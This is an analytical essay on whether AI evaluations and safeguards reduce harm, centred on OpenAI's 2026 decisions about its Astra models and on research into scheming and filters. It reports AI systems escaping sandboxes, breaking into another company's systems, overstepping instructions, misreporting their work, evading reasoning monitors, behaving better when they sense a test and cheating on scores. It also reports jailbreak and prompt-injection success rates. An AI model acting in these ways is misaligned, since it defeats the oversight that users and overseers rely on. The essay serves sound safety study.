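In *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, the campaigner Holly Elmore argues that people know too little about advanced AI to be persuaded by scientific findings alone, and that the findings must come with "recommendations and policies and enforcement attached." Jim Babcock replies that evaluations also help experts keep track of the situation. That is true, but this knowledge reduces harm only if it changes what the experts or others do.

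Governments can also respond without changing any AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines and keeping offline backups of computer systems. People who misuse AI cannot avoid these measures by switching to another model, so displacement is less of a problem. There is little evidence yet about how well they work against harm involving AI.

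Deterrence is more like an exception. A developer who expects testers to find a dangerous ability may take more care during training, before there is any result to act on. If its model then passes the test, nobody has to respond. But the developer took care because it expected a bad result to have consequences, such as a delayed release or a fine. It would have much less reason to do so if it knew that testers shuffled their reports or that nothing would follow from a bad one. The second premise therefore needs a small amendment, because a response can sometimes reduce harm merely because people expect it. The threat of consequences can also backfire by encouraging a developer to train its model to hide the ability during testing instead of making the model safer.

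Evaluations can improve safeguards by revealing their failures to researchers. For example, testers may find that a model refuses a dangerous question in English but answers it in another language, and the developer can then fix this. Barnett and Thiergart also expect evaluations to improve scientific understanding of how abilities develop. Users of later models may benefit, just as research on gene variants may help later patients. Using evaluations to improve safeguards could be especially valuable. In the numerical example, an evaluation programme that helped researchers double the safeguards' effect would avert another 81 units, nine times the gain from perfect detection.

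Evaluations can also warn of dangers in models that do not exist yet. Testers look for precursor abilities, simpler skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this kind of early warning and describes two ways it can fail. Testers may misjudge how dangerous models have become, or notice too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They say nobody can show that the simpler skills will come first, and that both kinds of skill could appear together after a single improvement in training.

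Even a reliable warning only gives people time, and the extra time did not help women with rising CA125 live longer. Early warning about AI helps if people use the time to build safeguards that would not otherwise be ready.

### Do evaluations delay stronger action?

Some critics think that evaluations are worse than having none, because they take the place of stronger measures. They argue that testing makes sense only if laws force developers to act on the results, and that the money and talent spent on tests should go towards passing such laws. They also object to letting developers continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, because the public then bears the risk whenever the tests miss something. Outside testers may also hesitate to criticise a developer that can take away their access to its models.

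In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht thinks that evaluations can usefully inform both developers and policymakers, but he lists the "normalization of inaction" among their risks. If testers repeatedly announce alarming results and nothing happens, people may come to treat such results as normal.

Defenders reply that some laws already exist. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. A law that limits dangerous models also needs people who can identify them, so it may be easier to pass if experienced testers are already at work. The United States did not require proof that new drugs were effective until 1962, after decades of weaker regulation and the thalidomide disaster. Critics can answer that with AI there may not be time for decades of gradual progress, or a chance to learn from a disaster.

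This disagreement is about the third premise, because it depends on what people would do without evaluations. Suppose, in the case most favorable to the critics, that an evaluation regime averts 81 of the 500 units but makes any stronger action impossible. If the alternative were a law putting the same safeguards on every model, with no displacement, it would avert 150 units. Giving up evaluations would then be worthwhile only if doing so gave the law a greater than 54% chance of passing. If the alternative were a ban on dangerous models that averted all 500 units, a chance of just over 16% would be enough.

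Critics who want a ban therefore need to believe only that evaluations make one less likely, even if they already consider it unlikely. That belief is doubtful, because an evaluation that clearly demonstrated danger could also win support for a ban. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would combine evaluation with strong action by requiring developers to stop unless they can justify relying on their tests. It would also shift the burden of proof to developers, as the critics want, though developers would accept that burden only if a law required them to.

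## Whether AI evaluation results change decisions

The example with 500 units of harm assumed that developers act on 80% of what evaluations flag. In one real case in 2026, OpenAI had to apply its safety framework, which contains its if-then commitments, to a model that crossed the highest threshold.

A safety framework is a set of rules linking evaluation results to actions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such frameworks share, including a timetable for evaluations and a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Such a rule is most useful when everyone can see which result triggers it, who applies it and when they may set it aside.

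### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
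| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |
| Response | Security controls and, for biology and hacking, safeguards against misuse before release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard |

The word "specified" makes the halt weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could end it by writing down a standard. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development. The 2025 text gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update the text before any model reached Critical.

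OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final decision on whether it has is a judgment based on all the evidence. This is sensible, though it makes the rule harder to enforce. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance about the misuse safeguards would be enough.

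An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation or act without one. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. So the people who first decide whether to delay a model are also responsible for the business that would pay for the delay.

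Outsiders have some influence through the law. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and so may have violated California's AI safety law. OpenAI disputes this. A violation could reportedly cost the company millions of dollars (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

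### Exceptions for competitors

Stopping may achieve little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, because people who want to misuse a model can switch to that one. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

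The last condition limits a race to the bottom, because if two developers both follow it, neither may have weaker safeguards than the other. But a single developer with no safeguards would set the minimum close to zero, and OpenAI's standards would then depend on its own judgment of the overall risk.

Anthropic's exception is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only after a competitor releases something dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise a pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer makes that promise for periods when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. An objection is that developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the promise lapses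 when people need it most.

Anthropic has still slowed down since dropping the promise. In August 2026, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

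Google DeepMind also made its promises conditional. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework ties safeguards to "critical capability levels", but the company added that its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the most serious risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must respond, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then reassess the risks. However, developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. METR (2025) published a safety policy template based mainly on this chapter, but warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

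OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's law. OpenAI still relies on its separate Preparedness Framework for its approach to the most serious risks.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but continued other work on the model.

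This was less than a halt. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not yet apply, because the model might be Critical but had not been found to be, or that its stricter controls specified the standard the framework asked for. Both arguments are reasonable, which shows how much room for interpretation the rule leaves. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching this point, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting it on 18 August.

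Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

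On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and declared its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced hacking, and planned to extend this to more people doing defensive work. The most serious rating in OpenAI's framework therefore led to a delay of a few weeks, tighter security and restrictions on some features.

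Some of this would probably have happened without the evaluations. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not among these agents. OpenAI immediately paused some research and later stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, so the company might have made the two-week pause whatever the tests had shown.

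One measure is easier to attribute to the tests. OpenAI's new monitoring rules covered training and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, because of the Astra results, OpenAI extended monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools. The break-in alone would not have been a reason to single out Astra.

The tests probably also contributed to the limits on hacking features. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted Astra to be generally available and did not think keeping powerful models to "a chosen few" was a good strategy. The company still restricted the features. But models rated High already needed safeguards against misuse before release, and OpenAI had been strengthening these with every launch since February. Astra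 would therefore have had some restrictions even without the Critical rating, so only the additional restrictions can be attributed to the tests.

The release also depended on reassuring results. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and tested whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of when it was being evaluated, which makes its good behaviour less informative. A misleadingly good result can also change a decision by letting a release go ahead.

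### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It cancelled the release in late September because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company's explanation was that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

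Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a powerful model is safe by showing that it follows instructions consistently. The framework lists such faults as escaping from a restricted environment and lying to please a user as evidence against this. But it sets no limit on how often a model may do these things before OpenAI has to withhold it, so the decision was a judgment rather than the automatic result of a score.

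It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without testing GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, another model in training had used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. After that, the company may have been less willing to release any model that exceeded its instructions. Still, somebody had to observe GPT-6.1 Astra to learn that it exceeded them. Without OpenAI's tests, customers would probably have discovered the faults after the release.

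OpenAI may also have given up little by cancelling the release. An assistant that oversteps its instructions and reports its work poorly is a bad product as well as a safety risk, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. The cancellation is therefore good evidence that a test can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that is popular with customers and dangerous only in the hands of criminals. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, which was closer to that case.

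Less than two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In the system card, the safety report for a new model, OpenAI again rates it Critical for hacking. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found the model had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted its refusals before release.

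Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. The published comparison is between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may well be much better than the cancelled version. But OpenAI has not published a limit that GPT-6.1 exceeded and GPT-6.2 met, and outsiders can't tell how close the decision on GPT-6.2 was.

The company has since made its procedure more formal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

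### Tests and accidents

The table lists OpenAI's main decisions in order.

| 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Paused some research, then stopped some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical for hacking | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, and monitored all its use of tools |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Released it two days later, with limits on hacking features |
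| 20 September | A model in training had reached the internet | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped instructions and reported poorly on its work | Cancelled the release |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra | Released it |

The broadest interruptions to research and training followed accidents, while the evaluation results mostly affected individual models. This may be because an accident is harder to dispute than a test. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas a sceptic can object to a test result because testers asked the model to misbehave.

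That break-in happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, when the agents compromised another company's systems. OpenAI first responded to the damage caused by the testing, not to the score, much as a doctor might respond to a colonoscopy that perforated the bowel. The break-in did lead to a better test, because OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to build the test in which Astra never attacked the security systems.

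All these cases come from one company, which chose what to publish about them. If an evaluation worried its staff and they did nothing, outsiders may never have heard of it. The cases show that results can change decisions, but not how often they do. It is also uncertain how stable the arrangements are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

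### Finding out too late

OpenAI can now react quickly once it knows about a problem. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. IT之家 reports that a central control can then stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

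But a response can begin only after somebody or something notices the incident. Detection and reporting were much slower in an incident involving a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance system for older people. The access took place in June 2026 and was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September. A better monitor could have shortened the first delay but not the second, which lasted at least ten days and depended on people deciding to pass the information on.

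Nobody could investigate or prevent a recurrence until the discovery, and the government could not use what others already knew to check its own systems until it was notified. A linking rule can deal with the delay between discovery and notice by setting a deadline for telling those affected. Without such a rule, early detection may help only the organisation that made the discovery.

Before the summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the internal use and training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or task in which a model could use tools, and these gaps could produce the first kind of delay.

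### Getting used to alarming results

When a developer ignores an evaluation result, the damage may extend beyond that one bad decision. Leicht argues that every evaluation without consequences makes later ones less influential. When he wrote, OpenAI's o1 was a recent model and no country required models to achieve particular evaluation results before release. Developers published worrying findings and released their models anyway, and testers seldom recommended against it.

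Leicht thinks this leaves testers in an awkward position. If the results show that a model is seriously dangerous, testers should be demanding that the developer stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, as he believed at the time, then dramatic reporting gives everyone a reason to discount the next warning. Critics of regulation can later point out that testers were worried about o1, that OpenAI released it, and that nothing terrible happened.

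Such habits could do a lot of harm. In the example with 500 units of harm, suppose that an ignored warning lowers the chance that developers act on later ones from 80% to 70%. The harm averted each year would fall from 81 units to about 71, so running an accurate evaluation and ignoring it would add about ten units of harm a year. This is consistent with Howard's result that free information never has a negative value, because his result applies to a single sensible decision-maker, while here ignoring one result changes how people treat the others.

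OpenAI's decisions in 2026 mostly count against the prediction. If people had become used to alarming results, the company's responses should have weakened over the year. Instead, it took more precautions after the first Critical rating than after earlier High ratings, and weeks later it cancelled a release. Leicht could reply that the Hugging Face break-in, not the evaluations, had made people pay attention again. He could also point to GPT-6.2 Astra, a second Critical model, which OpenAI was releasing by November. thezvi commented "To be expected" on the news that it was the company's best model yet at hacking, but was far from calm in the same review about its ability to evade monitoring. One blogger's lack of surprise about hacking is therefore only slight evidence that people had become used to alarming results.

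The argument about o1 could return in a new form. If GPT-6 Astra causes no obvious disaster, some people will conclude that the Critical rating was a false alarm. They may be right, or the safeguards may have prevented the harm. The same uncertainty applies to Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

Leicht proposes that someone turn each set of results into a recommendation, ranging from not releasing the model to releasing it without limits, and state whether the results concern the present model or the general direction of progress. Someone other than the testers could do this. Outsiders could then at least see when a developer had gone against a recommendation, which is difficult now because there often isn't one.

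### A rule for every developer

A developer that acted on recommendations while others did not would still bear the cost of doing so. InfoCom reports that OpenAI now wants its competitors' help with this problem. The company cites its own pause as a costly choice it made without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Around the start of December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed level of ability.

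Such a rule would weaken the case for exceptions like Anthropic's, since a developer that stopped would know its competitors faced the same requirement. But OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce it and what role governments would play. Without enforcement, the rule could give an advantage to any developer that broke it.

The proposal also needs a measurement that all developers can trust. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Better reasoning could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity, and a rule based mainly on perplexity would then fail to trigger. OpenAI also calculated its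 published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

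## Whether the triggered safeguards reduce harm

After rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, OpenAI relied on monitoring, tighter security and limits on who could use certain features. The rating could be correct even if these measures protected nobody. The example with 500 units of harm used invented figures for how much harm safeguards stop and how much of that harm is displaced.

Most evidence on safeguards comes from tests. A developer can show that a filter blocks most of a set of dangerous requests, or that a retrained model deceives people less often in staged situations. These results are surrogates for reduced harm, just as the NHS-Galleri trial used late-stage diagnoses as a surrogate for deaths.

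### Misuse filters

A misuse filter checks what people ask a model and what it answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filters are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and fail against some deliberate attacks.

Attackers have an advantage because they can try again. If a filter has an independent 95% chance of blocking each attempt, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. The real chance could be higher, because people learn from failure, or lower, if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

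The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell but remained fairly high.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023 and published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. According to the government's announcement of the findings, safeguards are improving, but testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way, and protection varied between companies. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* reports that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around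 a model's safeguards, rose from minutes to several hours.

A safeguard that takes several hours of expert work to bypass will deter a casual misuser but not a well-funded criminal group. If whoever finds a method shares it, other attackers don't have to repeat the work. But a developer that learns of the method can fix the weakness, and attackers then have to find another. If attackers need a week to find each method and the developer needs a day to block it, the model is exposed about an eighth of the time. If those times are reversed, it is exposed seven-eighths of the time.

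The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowd-sourced project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers can train models to resist attacks like these, but attackers have consistently found new ones.

Developers combine several safeguards, such as refusal training, a filter on requests, and a filter on answers. If each of three safeguards misses 20% of attacks, 0.8% of attacks get past all three when the failures are independent, but 20% do when all three miss the same attacks. Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how much their failures overlap, so developers also have to test the whole system.

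Even a good test of the whole system measures only how hard the system is to misuse, not how many criminals give up or what the others do instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI. It also found that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

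### Limiting access to gain time

A developer can also restrict who uses a model. It might first give access to organisations that defend hospitals, banks or power networks, so that they can find and repair flaws in their software before criminals have an equally capable model. This requires a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

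How long such a head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. The results for the main simulated network are below.

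| Open-weight model | Test | Comparison with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Similar to Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

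The last row shows that DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks than the headline estimate suggests. AISI treats its results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the networks have no defenders. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The open models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests, and the models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

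If the same gap applied to the April 2026 models, open models would match them between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat such large advances, so the head start could be longer.

Suppose a model would add 500 units of harm a year once criminals had it or an equivalent. Keeping it from them for six months prevents 250 units. If defenders use those months to make repairs that halve the added harm, they prevent another 250 units in every later year. Most of the possible benefit therefore comes from the repairs.

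AISI estimated how long a head start defenders have but did not measure how they use it. It notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. To show that this encouragement reduced harm, researchers would need to show that organisations repaired more flaws during the head start, and that criminals later succeeded less often against them than against organisations that had made fewer repairs.

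### Displacement

Displacement is often partial because the substitute may be worse. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed without AI, 8% succeed with the best open model, and 10% succeed with the best closed model. If the closed model's developer blocks every attacker and they all switch to the open model, the success rate falls from 10% to 8%. The closed model added five percentage points to the success rate and the safeguard removes only two, so the other three points, or 60% of the added harm, are displaced to the open model.

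Once the open model catches up, the safeguard no longer prevents any harm by people willing to switch to it. It still stops people who don't know about the open model or won't bother to set it up. For everyone else, a perfect filter on a new closed model would remain useful against hacking for roughly 4 to 7 months, the time the open model takes to catch up.

The filter is still useful. If the developers of all the best models decided that filters were pointless, none of them would install one, and attackers would have the strongest models immediately. Safeguards on leading models also give people time to prepare defences that work against any model.

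Displacement is harder to prevent once a developer has released a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can correct a faulty filter for everyone, ban a user or withdraw the model. But people can run their own copies of an open model on private computers, where the developer cannot see what they do or make them install an update. Websites that host models can take one down, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone who already has a copy can still keep and share it.

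Theft of a model's weights would create the same problem, so protecting the weights is also a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

Some measures remain in place after release. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be ten times more effective than defences added after training at stopping people from retraining a model for harmful purposes, though it may also remove useful abilities. OpenAI used some such techniques for the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that even versions retrained for misuse did not reach its High thresholds.

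OpenAI could run that test before the release, while it could still keep the weights private. If an evaluation finds a dangerous ability after the weights are public, the finding can help defenders prepare, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model. A developer can partly avoid this problem by releasing a model to progressively larger groups and publishing the weights last.

Open weights also have large benefits. Researchers can study the models, hospitals can use them without sending patients' records to another company, and people can adapt them to languages that large developers neglect. One way to weigh these benefits against the danger is to estimate how much risk a release adds to what existing models already pose, but small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, even though each release looked acceptable compared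 with the one before.

### Retraining a model to stop deceiving people

Some safeguards change the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The two organisations studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

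The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse any task it cannot do without breaking them. Other researchers built the test situations separately, so that a model could not pass just by repeating what it had learned in training. Across more than 180 of these tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

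The training also made the models better at recognising tests. To find out whether this helped produce such a good result, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed signs that a model thought it was being tested, and less common when they added such signs. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its work is real. Similarly, a patient's blood pressure may look well controlled because he takes his pills only in the week before he sees his doctor.

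In an extreme case, a model's awareness of being tested could account for the whole reduction. Suppose a model acts covertly 13% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test, and at first it recognises no tests. If training taught it to recognise 97% of them and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI suggests only that awareness may explain some of the reduction, and nothing it reports implies that awareness explains all of it, but the headline figures alone cannot rule that out.

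OpenAI also tested conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, including ones in which a model might falsely claim to have finished a task. Retraining reduced deception in these conversations by just over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. This improvement was smaller than in the other tests, and OpenAI does not fully understand why, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The conversations included prompts that might tempt a model to deceive, so these percentages are not rates of deception in everyday use.

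A more convincing study would examine the retrained model's real work. Reviewers could take a random sample of tasks the model reported as complete, check whether they were, and compare the results with the older model's. Any improvement would directly benefit users, and the tasks would give the model fewer signs that it was being tested. The method would miss rare but serious deception unless the sample was very large.

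### Letting AI look for the fixes

Researchers can test only a limited number of training methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and used the score to choose what to try next.

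The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. In Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour.

An agent that tries 150 methods against the same tests is likely to find some that improve the scores without improving the model much. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues kept one set of tests for each behaviour hidden from the agents, and the top method did better than no retraining on all ten hidden sets. They also had another AI model invent new situations and question the retrained models over several turns, and these models nearly always behaved better. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

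When Chen and colleagues had agents improve scores on only one set of tests, the improvement did not carry over to other sets. A developer that uses the same test to design and evaluate a safeguard may therefore see a large improvement that other tests would not show.

The researchers also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score, though a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but a more deceptive agent might be harder to catch.

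The fixes may have had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points on a test. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study was too small to show how much of this was due to chance.

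In a more realistic task, the researchers had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more aware of tests, which partly addresses the problem in OpenAI's study. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so 65% may be somewhat too high.

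Chen and colleagues describe their tests as only proxies for how models behave in use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive further training. The agents also need a test before they can start, so they cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare for anybody to have written one. Better detection can therefore help produce a better response here, if the test reflects what people care about.

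### A banned account

A developer can also respond to an individual user. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, a person reviewed it, and the company banned it. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to DW.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the ban in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for telling the police. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees had debated whether to contact the authorities. Sam Altman later apologised to the town because the company had not contacted them.

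The system found an account that deserved attention, and OpenAI banned it. A ban only stops somebody from using an account. It can prevent harm that depends on the model's help, but it does little about a person who is dangerous without it. A referral to the police is aimed at the person, though nobody knows whether one would have prevented this shooting. That would have depended on what the police learned and what they could lawfully and effectively have done eight months earlier.

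Banning an account without calling the police can be reasonable, because a mistaken ban does much less harm than a mistaken police visit. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. A system that flags 80% of these people and 0.01% of everyone else would flag 80 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers can improve on this, but they also make mistakes, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

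OpenAI has since changed its threshold for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary explains that the new criteria allow for users who may be close to violence but have not discussed a target, a method and a time. OpenAI would now refer the same account. The change should bring more dangerous people to police attention, along with more harmless ones. Whether it reduces violence depends on how the police respond.

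OpenAI also discovered, after the attacker's name became public, that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company already had a system for detecting banned users who return, and has promised to improve it. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the second account, so it is unclear whether she used it to get around the ban, but it shows that banning an account does not necessarily exclude the person.

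The number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of how much harm the bans prevent. It would be more useful to know how many banned users come back, how many move to another service, and what happens after each referral. Researchers could compare people just above and just below the threshold for referral, as they did with Wisconsin's dropout scores. But serious violence is so rare that the comparison might take many years.

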